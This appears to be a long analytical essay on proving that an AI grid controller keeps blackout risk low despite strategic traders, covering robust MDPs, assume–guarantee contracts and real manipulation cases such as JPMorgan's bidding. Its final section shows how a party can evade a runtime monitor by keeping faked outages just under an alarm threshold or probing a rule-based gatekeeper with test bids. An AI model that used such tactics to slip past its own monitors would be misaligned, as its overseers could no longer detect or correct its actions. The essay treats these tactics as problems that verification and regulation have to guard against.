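As before, C is one set of starting conditions, I is the set of all plausible ones, and p is the tolerated risk. The controller's policy, π, is the rule for what it does in each situation. A joint strategy, σ, is the corresponding rule for all the traders together, and Σ is the set of joint strategies the modeller considers possible. The probability P covers only chance events such as breakdowns and weather. Because π is fixed before σ varies, Σ can include joint strategies in which a trader knows exactly how the controller works.

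The formula assigns probabilities to breakdowns but requires the proof to hold whatever traders do. If the proof also had to hold for every possible pattern of breakdowns, it would have to cover all the plants failing at once, and no grid would pass. Assigning a probability to withholding would repeat the engineer's mistake with the four-unit firm.

That firm's grid shows how the condition works. The table gives the risk of a blackout for each number of units the firm might offer, with different amounts of perfectly reliable backup that the operator controls:

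| Backup | 4 offered | 3 offered | 2 offered | 1 offered | 0 offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048% | 0.725% | 9.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 MW | 0.0006% | 0.0125% | 0.25% | 5% | 100% |
| 200 MW | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A certificate exists only if the largest number in the row is within the 0.1 per cent limit, and only 200 MW of backup achieves this.

Over many hours, the number of possible strategies is enormous, but the verifier doesn't have to go through them one by one. A certificate can assign each state s of the grid a number V(s), which is an upper bound on the risk from that state onward. A simple program then checks that:

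- V(s) is never negative, and is 1 wherever harm has already occurred;
- in every other state, whatever the traders do next, the average of V over the possible next states is no higher than V(s);
- V is at most p in every starting state.

If all this is true, the risk is at most p, because nothing the traders do can raise the average of V. The argument covers traders who remember everything that has happened, since the checker has examined every action they can take in every state.

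Computer scientists study such problems as robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a controller chooses actions and known probabilities determine the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the robust version as a game against an adversary called "nature", which picks the probabilities from a permitted set to do the controller the most harm. Established model checkers, including PRISM, can solve many of these problems. The verifier also doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the traders will reach, because it needs only the worst result.

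### Traders who react to the controller

The set Σ has to include both fixed timetables and strategies that respond to what the controller does. Suppose the controller must recharge a large battery for one hour each day and picks the hour at random. A firm can take one of its units offline for one hour a day. The grid can cope with either event alone, but customers lose power if both happen in the same hour.

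If the modeller lists only the firm's 24 possible timetables, the hour when the battery charges matches the hour when the firm switches off its unit with a probability of 1/24, or 4.2 per cent, whichever timetable the firm follows. A controller with a daily risk limit of 5 per cent would pass. But a firm that notices the battery charging can switch off its unit at that moment, and if it does so every day, customers lose power every day.

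The safety argument therefore depends on what the firm can see and when. If the firm had to decide about each hour before learning whether the battery was charging, its best strategy would succeed only 4.2 per cent of the time. Suilen and colleagues point out that some methods assume nature cannot see the controller's latest action, that this assumption can change the result, and that researchers often leave it unstated. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) both have nature move after the controller. This is the cautious choice for a market, where trading software may react to a price change within seconds. It also means that the controller gains nothing by randomising.

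The limit of one hour a day links the firm's choices in different hours. A verifier that treated each hour separately would include cases where the firm withholds its unit all day, so the proof would be sound but too cautious. The modeller can keep the limit by recording in the state whether the firm has already used its hour.

ARIA has funded theory for models of this kind, and its teams include specialists in imprecise probability, which works with sets of probabilities instead of single ones. Dalrymple wanted one mathematical framework to cover both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has grounds for choosing a probability, and Ammann kept this aim in 2026. One candidate comes from infra-Bayesianism, which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop. An infra-Bayesian agent values a plan by its lower expectation, which is its average result under the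 least favourable hypothesis in a set. If a safe outcome counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, requiring a lower expectation of at least 1 − p is the same as the worst-case condition. The theory also gives a consistent way to update the whole set as evidence arrives, and it allows for environments that respond to the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) lists markets among such environments and presents what it calls the first working version of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents, but only in small problems without changing states, which are far simpler than a grid.

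### Irrational, colluding and very capable traders

The worst-case condition does not refer to profit, beliefs or intelligence. If the proof covers the withholding of all four units, it holds whether a firm withholds them to raise the price, because it misreads the market or because its staff are on strike. Two colluding firms can do no more harm than the worst joint strategy in Σ, provided Σ lets both withhold at once. An AI agent, however well it plans, can likewise do no more harm than the worst strategy in Σ, provided Σ includes the actions it can take.

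Suppose a company's AI agent controls 50,000 car chargers of 7 kW each. The modeller may not know what the agent has learned or what it is trying to achieve. But the agent can't add or remove more than 350 MW of demand, because that is all the chargers can draw. If the grid can absorb a swing of 350 MW at any moment, the proof doesn't need a model of the agent.

A worst-case proof helps with an objection about the limits of computation. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every AI agent that runs programs as tools, whether it will ever run a dangerous one. Their basic case is an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one if the first ever finishes. Predicting what this agent will do means predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that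 no general method can do that. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but remains intractable. A worst-case proof doesn't require an answer, because it assumes that the agent may do anything the chargers allow. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, a good reason to check joint strategies instead of certifying traders one at a time.

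The method also removes the need to model how gas prices, credit and regulators might cause a power plant to shut. An owner might shut a plant because it has run out of emission permits or has not been paid, but the model already allows the plant to shut for any reason. The model still has to allow for large enough losses, because a credit crisis like California's can stop many small generators at once, and a proof that allowed for the loss of only one would fail.

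The list must still be complete, so listing known schemes such as Ricochet and Death Star is not enough. It is safer to describe how much power each trader can physically put in or take out at each of its grid connections, and to assume that its schedules and declarations may be false. An imaginary loop of power then causes no harm, because the proof does not rely on the schedule. The list should include exports, which are easy to forget and contributed to both of New England's reserve shortages in 2025. Even a physical description can miss something if a trader gains control of equipment it does not own, for instance by breaking into a rival's computers.

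### The N-1 rule

Grid operators already plan for one kind of worst case. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working after the loss of any single large element, such as a generator or a transmission line. The rule applies regardless of the cause or likelihood of the loss.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid lost more generation than its standards required it to cover. According to Utility Week, the standards required enough fast-acting response to cover the largest single loss, which that day was a group of three generators with a combined capacity of 967 MW. *GB Power System* (2019), an interim report on the incident, put the response held at 1,000 MW. Lightning is thought to have struck a transmission line, and several generators disconnected almost simultaneously. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found in its *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* that the combined loss of two large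 generators and some smaller local ones had disrupted more than a million consumers.

The N-1 rule counts pieces of equipment and assumes that they rarely fail together. Lightning rarely disconnects several generators at once, but a firm that owns several can do so whenever it likes. The grid with the four-unit firm passes the N-1 test because any two of the firm's units can fail without anyone losing power, but if the firm withholds two, the next breakdown causes a blackout. To protect against withholding, the rule would have to require the grid to survive the loss of everything that any single firm owns.

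New England's grid operator bases its reserve requirements on the two largest potential losses. This is stricter than N-1, but the operator still counts losses by equipment rather than by owner.

### Pivotal suppliers

Economists already have a measure that counts owners. The residual supply index shows how close the largest supplier is to being pivotal, or indispensable for meeting demand:

residual supply index = (total available supply − largest supplier's supply) / (demand + required reserve)

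The largest supplier is pivotal when the index is below 1. In the grid with the four-unit firm, where the other sellers are perfectly reliable and the required reserve is zero, the index is (1,200 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.8. Without the firm, the grid would be (1 − 0.8) × 1,000 = 200 MW short, which equals the backup that restored the guarantee.

The reserve term matters when other plants can fail. In the five-plant system, supply was 1,300 MW, demand was 950 MW and the largest plant was 300 MW. Without reserve, the index would be 1,000 / 950, or about 1.05, and no owner would seem pivotal. But if one owner shut a 300 MW plant, a single breakdown among the rest could leave customers without power. Adding 300 MW of reserve to demand to cover that breakdown lowers the index to 1,000 / 1,250, or 0.8 again, with a shortfall of 250 MW. With 250 MW of reliable backup, and the oil plant already running,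 customers would be at risk only if two of the four remaining plants failed in the same hour. The probability of this is at most six in a million, well within the limit of one in 10,000.

How often real suppliers are pivotal depends on when one asks. The internal market monitor that wrote ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) tested both the day-ahead market and each five-minute interval in real time:

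| Year | Day-ahead hours with a pivotal supplier | Real-time intervals with a pivotal supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.2% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 0.9% | 24.9% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 37.3% |
| 2024 | 2.2% | 33.3% |
| 2025 | 4.1% | 32.6% |

The real-time figures are higher partly because a plant that is off and slow to start cannot help within minutes. In this test, a supplier is pivotal if the operator needs it to both meet demand and maintain reserves, so losing it would not always cause a blackout. But about a third of the time in 2025, the region could not have met demand and maintained its usual reserves if one supplier had withdrawn.

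Suppliers seem to have made little use of this power. The monitor estimated that they priced 1.3 per cent of capacity out of the real-time market on average, and found no increase when reserves were low. A supporter of game models could argue that worst-case backup guards against behaviour that hardly happens. But those figures come from a market without an AI controller, and suppliers might respond to one differently.

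### What backup costs

New England's capacity auctions give a rough price for backup. Capacity for 2025–26 cost $3.06 per kilowatt-month in the final auction, and early re-auctions for the next two years cleared at about $5. At those prices, 200 MW of backup would cost between $7.3 million and $12 million a year. The imaginary grid spends about $263 million a year on energy, using 1,000 MW all year at $30 per megawatt-hour, so backup would add 3 to 5 per cent.

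This assumes backup that never fails. If the backup consisted of 100 MW units that each failed 5 per cent of the time, like the firm's own, the operator would need 400 MW to keep the risk under 0.1 per cent with the firm offering nothing. With 10 MW batteries that failed at the same rate, it would need only 26 of them, or 260 MW, because each failure would remove a smaller part of the total.

The backup must also be independent of the traders it protects against. A plant owned by the four-unit firm would give that firm a fifth unit to withhold. Plants with different owners can still share a physical weakness. During New England's reserve shortage of 24 June 2025, combined-cycle gas plants performed particularly badly because of the heat and restrictions on gas pipelines. Capacity prices may understate the cost of independent backup, because they are paid to plants that can also earn money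 by selling energy. A plant that stood apart from the market would need a higher payment.

For a whole region, the cost of backup depends mainly on how many firms might withhold at the same time. If New England needed 25,000 MW for demand and reserves in an hour when the residual supply index fell to 0.9, replacing the largest supplier would take 2,500 MW of backup, at about $92–150 million a year. ISO New England puts the market cost of reserves and other balancing services in 2025 at $191 million. ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE market monitor issues 2025 report* gives the total cost of wholesale electricity as $15.0 billion, which the extra backup would raise by up to 1 per cent.

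Protecting against collusion would cost far more. The four largest suppliers provided 42 per cent of New England's energy in 2025. If the proof had to hold when all four withdrew together, the operator would need about 10,000 MW in the imaginary hour, less any surplus elsewhere. That is about a third of the region's capacity requirement, and nobody could buy that much at current auction prices.

Dalrymple hoped that better modelling would let operators keep less reserve than they do now. This method often requires more, which weakens the economic case for his programme. The savings would have to come from the physical side of the model, for example from more exact limits on how far wind output can fall in an hour.

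### When the list is too wide to prove anything

Backup costs depend on how much behaviour the modeller includes. The sceptic's objection applies again here, since a list of behaviours wide enough to be sound may make a proof impossible. If all five owners in the five-plant system can shut their plants at once, no dispatch will prevent a blackout. If only one owner can, a proof is possible at a moderate price, but the modeller is then assuming that the owners will not act together.

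This assumption can hide a large shortfall, as the example of two firms with two units each shows. Removing either firm alone leaves a residual supply index of 1.0, so neither is pivotal and the standard test gives no warning. Together they hold 400 MW. Removing both lowers the index to 0.8, and a proof that covers collusion needs the same 200 MW of backup as before. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about vacuous models is therefore strongest where several owners might withdraw capacity together.

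Physical limits can narrow the list of trader actions the proof must cover, without any assumptions about motives. Traders cannot export more than the lines out of the region can carry. A cold plant that needs six hours to start cannot reduce supply in the next ten minutes, since the operator was not counting on it. But physical limits do little to restrict withholding, because nothing physical stops an owner from switching off a running plant. The only certain physical limit on how much a firm can withhold is its total capacity, and a tighter limit would have to come from law or contract.

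Even a modest bound on what traders do can reduce the backup needed. If the operator could be sure that the four-unit firm would always offer at least three units, it would need only 100 MW of backup, half as much as without the bound, and the risk would be 0.0125 per cent. A bound of two units would not reduce the backup needed to meet the original limit, because the risk with 100 MW would be 0.25 per cent.

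Another reply is to accept that the gatekeeper will sometimes refuse. This works for actions the grid can do without. Stopping the controller from shutting an expensive oil plant for the afternoon or selling power to a neighbouring region costs money but leaves everyone supplied. However, refusing every dispatch plan would not end a shortage, as the case of the four-unit firm showed. A gatekeeper that refused whenever a supplier was pivotal in real time would have been unavailable in New England for almost a third of 2025. An operator could still use it the rest of the time, but would lack the guarantee when supply was tightest and the guarantee was most valuable.

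The gatekeeper could also publish a weaker guarantee. With 100 MW of backup, it could certify a risk of at most 0.25 per cent as long as the firm offers at least two units, and raise an alarm as soon as the firm offers fewer. This is more informative than a refusal, though it leaves customers exposed if the alarm comes too late to start another plant.

### Why the method works better for supply than for prices

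Physical specifications suit worst-case proofs because the physical harm traders can do has measurable limits. A firm with 400 MW of plant can remove at most 400 MW, and the operator can buy equipment to replace it. The amount of replacement capacity needed doesn't change if the firm becomes greedier or its software more capable.

A seller's asking price has no such limit. In the worst case for the grid with the four-unit firm, every seller asks for the cap of $750, and customers pay $750,000 for the hour instead of $30,000. The verifier can easily certify that the bill will not exceed $750,000, but this guarantee only restates the cap and would not reassure customers.

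The 200 MW of backup also does not keep the price down if the operator keeps it outside the auction for emergencies. It guarantees supply, but sellers can still ask for the price cap. To guarantee a low price in the worst case, the operator would need power at a known cost for nearly all of the demand, which would leave little to be settled by the market.

Long-term contracts can come close to this. If customers have already bought 900 MW at a fixed $40, only the last 100 MW can be priced at the cap, and the highest possible bill drops to $111,000. That ceiling is low enough to be useful if the sellers honour the contracts. California's utilities had no such protection, and the cap did not cover the grid operator's last-minute purchases, so no verifier could have proved a ceiling on the bill in the winter of 2000–2001.

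## The view that rules should keep traders' choices out of the proof

Worst-case proofs are expensive mainly because nothing physical stops an owner from switching off a plant, though a law or contract might. On this view, regulators should set limits on what crosses the boundary between the market and the grid, such as how much capacity a firm must offer, and the proof should take those limits as given instead of trying to predict traders. The world model then needs one line about the firm with four units ("it offers all four") in place of a theory of its bidding. How far anyone can trust that line depends on whether firms break the rule when doing so is profitable, or find a profitable way to comply that regulators did not expect.

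### Contracts between components

Engineers who verify large systems have a similar problem even without traders. A model of the whole system is too big to check at once, so they check each part separately, on stated assumptions about the rest. Amir Pnueli formulated this method, assume–guarantee reasoning, in the 1980s. An assume–guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), in which the component must meet the guarantee G as long as its surroundings meet the assumption A, but not otherwise. In the formal terms of *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid implementation satisfies "A implies G", and a valid environment satisfies A.

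For a grid, the two contracts might read:

- Market: as long as buyers pay on time, sellers offer at least a stated number of megawatts.
- Controller: as long as sellers offer that much, the risk of a blackout stays within the limit.

A modeller can calculate how much traders must promise. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes an operation called the quotient, which takes the contracts for a whole system and one of its components and returns the most permissive contract for the missing component that still lets the system meet its own. In the grid with the four-unit firm, where the limit is 0.1 per cent, the firm must promise to offer all four units if the operator has no backup, and at least three if the operator has 100 MW of backup. If the operator has 200 MW, the firm doesn't have to promise anything.

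A regulator can impose a stricter duty than this without redoing the proof. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that one contract refines another if it makes no additional assumptions and guarantees at least as much. Any component that satisfies the stricter contract then also satisfies the looser one.

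### When assumptions run in a circle

The market and the controller each rely on the other, which can make a proof circular. Suppose the controller promises to pay for reserve if firms offer their units, and the firms promise to offer them if the controller pays. If nobody offers and nobody pays, both sides have kept their contracts, because neither side's condition was met. So the two contracts alone don't show that customers will have power. The proof also needs a safe starting point and an order in time.

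Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule that respects this order. They treat each component as a Moore machine, a device whose output depends only on its current state and whose next state depends on its current state and its input. Let φ mean that the state is safe, α that the input meets the assumption, and γ that the output meets the guarantee. The component's certificate has two parts:

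- φ(current state) and α(input) together imply φ(next state);
- φ(current state) implies γ(output).

A wiring diagram shows which outputs feed which inputs, and it needs a certificate too. The components' guarantees, together with the system's assumptions about the outside world, must imply every component's assumption. The components' guarantees must also imply the system's guarantee. If these conditions hold and every component starts in a safe state, the system stays safe even if its wiring contains loops, because each output depends only on a state already proved safe.

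A day-ahead deadline can give a market this structure. Firms commit tomorrow's capacity before they see the dispatch, and the controller plans with that capacity. If firms can revise their offers after seeing the plan, and the controller can revise the plan in response within the same hour, they no longer act in a fixed order. The modeller would then need an equilibrium argument of the kind the rules were meant to avoid.

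Capucci and Myers also use Lyapunov functions to cover systems in which disturbances die away gradually. Each connection between components has a "slack", the amount that one component may add to the disturbances of the next. The slacks add up, and the whole system is stable only if their total is less than the natural decay. A market can fail a similar test, as when the controller bought an extra 100 MW of reserve and the four-unit firm responded by holding back another 100 MW, which cancelled the whole correction.

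ARIA funded both researchers. Their paper is about the algebra of certificates. It leaves practical tools to future work, as well as a fuller treatment of systems that involve chance, which a cap on blackout probability would need. The theory also assumes that each component keeps its contract, but a firm, unlike a pump, may have a reason to break one.

### What each rule lets the proof assume

Market rules differ in how much they can contribute to a proof about blackouts:

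| Rule | What the proof may assume | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Forward contract | A shortage doesn't profit the seller on power it has already sold | Purchases elsewhere that cancel the sale |
| Duty to offer capacity | Every working unit is on offer | Whether a unit reported as broken really is |
| Price cap | No offer exceeds the cap | How much sellers offer, and whether they export |
| Automatic replacement of offers | A pivotal seller's price stays near its estimated cost | Withheld units and errors in the estimate |
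| Ban on manipulation | Deception that investigators can prove doesn't pay | Schemes that nobody detects |
| Runtime monitor and backup controller | A serious breach comes to light while the backup can still cope | Breaches that look like ordinary breakdowns |

The duty to offer is the only rule that directly bounds the quantity the proof depends on. A price cap does little to stop a firm from withholding supply. In the four-unit example, every profit is proportional to the gap between the cap and the running cost of $30, so the firm's best response is to withhold two units whether the cap is $250 or $750. The lower cap cuts the gain from withholding from about $134,800 an hour to $41,200, which makes other rules easier to enforce.

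Automatic replacement of offers has a similar limit. Market software tests whether a seller is pivotal and, if it is, replaces its offer with an estimate of its costs. In the five-plant system, this would lower Gas North's offer from £199 to £60, but the false outage would then become Gas North's best choice, as it did under the cap on gas plants' offers.

### Forward sales and fines for the firm with four units

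Suppose the firm has sold 200 MW in advance at a fixed price. As in the two-firm example, it then gains nothing on that power when the price jumps to $750, and each 100 MW it fails to generate costs it $72,000. The table leaves out the fixed income from the contract, which is the same in every row:

| Units offered | Expected profit without contract | Expected profit with 200 MW sold | Blackout risk |
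|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1,984 | −$35 | 0.048% |
| 3 | $20,007 | −$531 | 0.725% |
| 2 | $136,800 | −$7,200 | 9.75% |
| 1 | $68,400 | −$75,600 | 100% |

Offering all four units is now the firm's best choice, and the risk returns to the 0.048 per cent that the engineer originally certified. This holds only if the contract covers at least about 195 MW. If the firm had sold only 190 MW, it would do best by withholding one unit, and the risk would be 0.725 per cent.

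The firm's reason for signing is less obvious. If it expects $136,800 an hour from withholding, it will want about $714 per megawatt-hour for the 200 MW, nearly as much as the cap. Buyers can get better terms by signing before supplies are short, or far enough ahead that a competitor could build a plant instead.

A fine for withholding avoids this negotiation. Withholding two units gains the firm $136,800 − $1,984, or about $134,800 an hour. If the regulator detects and punishes withholding 10 per cent of the time, the fine must exceed about $1.35 million for each hour of withholding. Making the firm also hand back its gains when caught lowers the figure only to $1.21 million. Better detection helps much more. If the regulator caught half of all cases, a fine of $270,000 an hour would be enough.

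These are large sums by the standards of American law. In 2005, Congress set FERC's maximum fine at $1 million per day for each violation. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, deterring a full day of withholding would take a fine of about $32 million, so the legal maximum would be enough only if FERC could count many separate violations in that day or detect withholding far more often.

### California after the crisis

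California used several of these rules together in 2001. In January, the state's Department of Water Resources began buying power for the utilities, which had lost their credit, and over the following months it signed long-term contracts worth more than $40 billion. In April, FERC ordered generators in California to offer CAISO all their available capacity in real time, and it limited prices during emergencies. In June, it extended the price limits to all hours and to the whole West. Traders then had much less reason to export power to escape California's cap, or to send it out and back as in Ricochet.

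Prices were back to normal by September, but it's unclear which rule brought them down, because gas also became cheaper, the summer was mild, customers cut their use and new plants opened. The contracts probably helped by removing the sellers' interest in high spot prices, as in the four-unit example. As the example also suggests, they were expensive because state officials had negotiated many of them near the peak of the crisis. California spent years trying to change the terms.

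More permanent rules followed. From late 2002, CAISO's software automatically lowered offers that were far above a plant's reference level and would have raised the market price substantially. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress gave FERC broad authority to prohibit manipulation, partly because of Enron's schemes.

### JPMorgan and the payments that made sellers whole

Some rules are meant to encourage honest sellers to offer their plants. A plant that starts on the grid operator's instructions may lose money if the market price is low. CAISO and MISO, its Midwestern counterpart, therefore topped up such a plant's revenue to the level of its bid. A trading arm of the bank JPMorgan turned these "make-whole" payments into its main source of profit from plants that were usually too expensive to run.

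FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) sets out how it worked at two gas-fired units in Huntington Beach, California:

1. JPMorgan priced each unit's minimum output at about $90 per megawatt-hour. That was twice the estimated cost, the most the rules allowed, while market prices averaged $30–35.
2. It offered to pay CAISO $30 per megawatt-hour to take any output above the minimum. The units then looked cheap overall, and CAISO's software selected them a day ahead.
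3. In real time, it priced the additional output slightly above the market, so the software turned the units back down to their minimum.
4. CAISO paid the full $90 bid for the minimum output, and its formula let JPMorgan keep market revenue for the same energy as well.

On 22 September 2010, one of the units lost $34,605 at market prices but received $159,987 in make-whole payments. Between September 2010 and March 2011, the two units together made $27 million. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5–2.0 billion by 2018 if the approach worked at every one of the company's California plants. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), CAISO had used the faulty formula since April 2009, before the scheme began, and expected to recover $52 million in overpayments from sellers, including JPMorgan.

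CAISO moved to close the loophole in March 2011, and JPMorgan found others. FERC's enforcement staff counted 12 strategies, ten of which JPMorgan began during their investigation. One relied on the fact that a large plant cannot shut down immediately. JPMorgan offered power cheaply for the last hours before midnight, and the next day it asked $999 for the first two hours after midnight, when market prices were around $12. The software had to let the plant wind down, so CAISO paid $999. The two grid operators asked FERC for five rule changes in response to JPMorgan's bidding.

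The enforcement staff also determined that JPMorgan could usually predict what the software would award, because it had studied how the software responded to test bids. Traders could probe a gatekeeper that follows fixed rules in the same way.

Most of the harm was financial, and a certificate about blackouts would still have held. One strategy came closer to affecting the physical system. In April 2011, JPMorgan sold CAISO balancing services that a plant can provide only when it runs well above its minimum output. It then priced its energy at $999, so the software turned the plants down too far to provide those services. CAISO's staff had to order the plants back up manually. A certificate that counted the services as available because JPMorgan had sold them would have relied on a false assumption until the staff stepped in.

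JPMorgan admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. It agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million of alleged profits. In *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), CAISO credited its own monitoring with detecting the bids. But a firm that anticipated the same settlement if caught would still expect to profit from such bids if it thought the chance of detection was below about 30 per cent.

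FERC defended its broad ban on manipulation by arguing that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", and many of its major cases involved no breach of a specific market rule. A broad ban makes sense for a regulator, which can decide afterwards whether a new scheme was fraud. But a verifier must establish which offers and schedules are possible before the controller acts, so a general ban on deception supports a proof only if someone can translate it into a definite bound on them.

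### Profits in other markets

A rule about offers may also fail because the trader profits outside the electricity sale. Suppose a trader sells 100 megawatt-hours of electricity at $10 per megawatt-hour less than it is worth, losing $1,000. If the sale lowers a published price index by $10 per megawatt-hour, and the trader holds a financial contract on 1,000 megawatt-hours that pays when the index falls, the contract earns $10,000. The trader makes $9,000 overall, though someone who saw only the electricity sale would see a loss.

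FERC accused Barclays of this sort of trading. Troutman's *JPMorgan Settles FERC Manipulation Allegations for $410 Million* (2013) reports that in July 2013 FERC ordered the bank and four of its traders to pay over $487 million for manipulating electricity markets in and around California from 2006 to 2008. FERC alleged that they took losses on physical power to benefit larger financial positions. Barclays contested the order and settled in 2017 for $105 million.

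A proof that relies on the electricity regulator for enforcement may assume a power that the regulator doesn't have. American Banker's *JPMorgan to Pay $410 Million in U.S. FERC Settlement* reports that in 2011 FERC fined Brian Hunter, a former trader at the hedge fund Amaranth, $30 million for manipulating contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange while raising the value of financial derivatives. An appeal court ruled in March 2013 that FERC had no jurisdiction to impose the fine.

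The forward contract has the same weakness. If the four-unit firm sells 200 MW in advance and an affiliate quietly buys back 100 MW, withholding two units becomes the firm's best choice again, and the risk returns to 9.75 per cent. The regulator therefore has to know the firm's net position across all markets, which firms consider sensitive information. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes research into certificates that outsiders can check without seeing confidential data. A firm could perhaps use one to show that it had sold at least 195 MW without revealing its contracts, but the certificate would cover only the accounts the firm included.

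### Britain's balancing market

Britain's system operator, now called NESO, buys its real-time corrections in a market called the Balancing Mechanism. One of Ofgem's several ways to bind the sellers is the general ban on manipulation in REMIT, an EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. CMS's *REMIT Update* describes penalties on several InterGen group companies for breaking this ban.

According to Current News' *Ofgem fines InterGen £37m for market manipulation in strong message*, InterGen deliberately misled the operator about what its plants could do when supplies were already tight. The operator therefore bought electricity it did not need, and InterGen gained about £12.8 million. The false signals made supply look scarcer than it was, so a proof based on them would have been too cautious about blackouts, at customers' expense. InterGen had to pay £37 million in total, about three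 times its gain, which is close to the ratio in the JPMorgan settlement.

Traders can submit wrong data by mistake. Ofgem's *ESB Independent Generation Trading Limited and Carrington Power Limited agree to pay* reports that two companies paid £6 million after inadvertently breaking the rules on the data they submitted. A contract in the proof has to allow for such mistakes as well as dishonesty.

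Generators' licences contain more specific conditions, one of which prohibits a generator from gaining excessively when a bottleneck in the grid leaves the operator with few alternatives. Ofgem's *Notice of penalty* to EP SHB imposed a £23.63 million fine for breaches between October 2019 and May 2021. Ofgem proposed the fine in 2023, more than two years after the breaches ended. Power Technology's *Ofgem calls for electricity generator to pay £23.6m fine* lists earlier payments that year of £6.12 million by Drax Pumped Storage and £9.78 million by SSE Generation. New Power's *Beatrice Offshore Wind Farm to make redress payment of £33M* reports that the wind farm later agreed to pay £33.14 million because it had charged too much to reduce its output. A penalty that comes years after the breach may still deter other firms, but it cannot correct a false assumption while the controller is running.

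Ofgem added another condition in October 2023. During the two previous winters, some generators had sold power from their gas plants a day ahead and then, shortly before the evening peak, cancelled their plans to run them. Once off, these plants had to stay off for hours, so the system operator paid very high prices to keep them running. The new condition, set out in Ofgem's *Final Decision to introduce Standard Licence Condition 20B* (2023), prohibits generators from using this inflexibility to obtain an excessive benefit. It covers plants that must stay off for more than an hour after stopping, and applies when generators cancel planned output after the operational day has begun at 5 a.m.

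A review by Ofgem (2025) compared winters before and after the change. It looked at tight days, when the forecast margin of spare capacity fell below 5 gigawatts at the evening peak:

| Winter | Tight days | Late cancellations by plants then paid to run | Average margin on those payments | Cases of gas units idle by plan from the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 51 | 22 | £421 per MWh | 147 |
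| 2023–24 | 23 | 9 | £75 per MWh | 69 |
| 2024–25 | 30 | 13 | £82 per MWh | 126 |

The margin, which is what remains after fuel and carbon costs, fell by about 80 per cent, and Ofgem estimates that this saved customers £17 million over two winters. The condition made cancelling less profitable, but late cancellations per tight day hardly changed, at 0.43, 0.39 and 0.43. Even with the condition in place, then, a proof could not assume that a plant scheduled to run will do so.

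Generators may have moved some of the strategy to the day before, when the condition doesn't apply. The number of idle units per tight day averaged 2.9 and 3.0 in the first two winters and 4.2 in the last. Ofgem considers the evidence inconclusive but does not rule out a shift. On 8 January 2025, there was little wind, and 2.9 gigawatts of links to continental Europe were out of service. Two gas plants had declared before 5 a.m. that they would switch off at about 1 p.m. NESO paid them between £2,900 and £5,750 per megawatt-hour to keep running, and neither broke the condition. Three gas plants received £19 million of the £20 million spent on balancing that day.

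Ofgem had considered a day-ahead version in 2023 but held back, partly because owners might then have less reason to bring plants back quickly from repairs. Its review also describes how the market can limit the strategy without a rule. Many owners tried to repeat it on 22 January, but margins improved during the day and they earned much less than plants that had sold their output at auction.

Earlier notice still helps with a proof about supply. A plant that announces by 5 a.m. that it will be off at 1 p.m. gives the operator eight hours to start a replacement, if one exists. NESO's margin on 8 January never fell below 3.7 gigawatts, and NESO took no emergency action. A guarantee against blackouts could have held all day, but a guarantee about bills would have required some explanation of why those two owners chose to switch off.

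High prices have continued. LondonLovesBusiness' *Gas power station paid £1.4m an hour as wind output collapses* reports that at least three gas plants received £1,500 per megawatt-hour one evening in autumn 2026. By then, NESO had issued seven notices of tight margins that year, compared with one in 2025. A high price during real scarcity isn't evidence of a breach, and Ofgem accepts that such prices can encourage investment.

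### A trader who stays within the monitored limits

Regulators often take years to establish what happened, so the controller needs a faster safeguard. A runtime monitor can compare the capacity on offer with the capacity the proof assumes. If the market offers less than the contract requires, the backup controller takes over and might hold more reserve, start slow plants early and stop exports. The monitor has to detect the shortfall early enough for these measures to work.

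A firm can disguise some breaches as genuine breakdowns. When the four-unit firm offers all its units, two or more are out of order in 1.4 per cent of hours, or about ten hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the monitor counts such hours and raises an alarm at 20, which genuine breakdowns alone would cause about once in 20 years. A firm that knows the threshold can fake enough outages to bring its total to 19 without triggering the alarm. It then withholds two units in about nine hours a month and gains $1.2 million. The average risk of a blackout rises to 0.17 per cent, above the limit of 0.1 per cent.

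Keeping the risk within the limit would require a stricter monitor that sounds the alarm at 14 hours, but an honest firm would then set it off in about one month in seven. Real outages last for days and cluster together, which makes them even harder to tell apart from withholding. The operator would do better to inspect plants or, without warning, order an idle unit to start, because only a working unit can comply.

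Reporting thresholds create similar gaps. In April 2026, Ofgem wrote to energy firms about their use of a 100 MW threshold to decide what counts as inside information that they must publish. Regulation Tomorrow's *Ofgem publication of inside information under REMIT Article 4* (2026) reports Ofgem's concern that this practice could harm market transparency. If a monitor relied on what firms published and ignored anything under 100 MW, five 90 MW outages would remove 450 MW without triggering an alarm.

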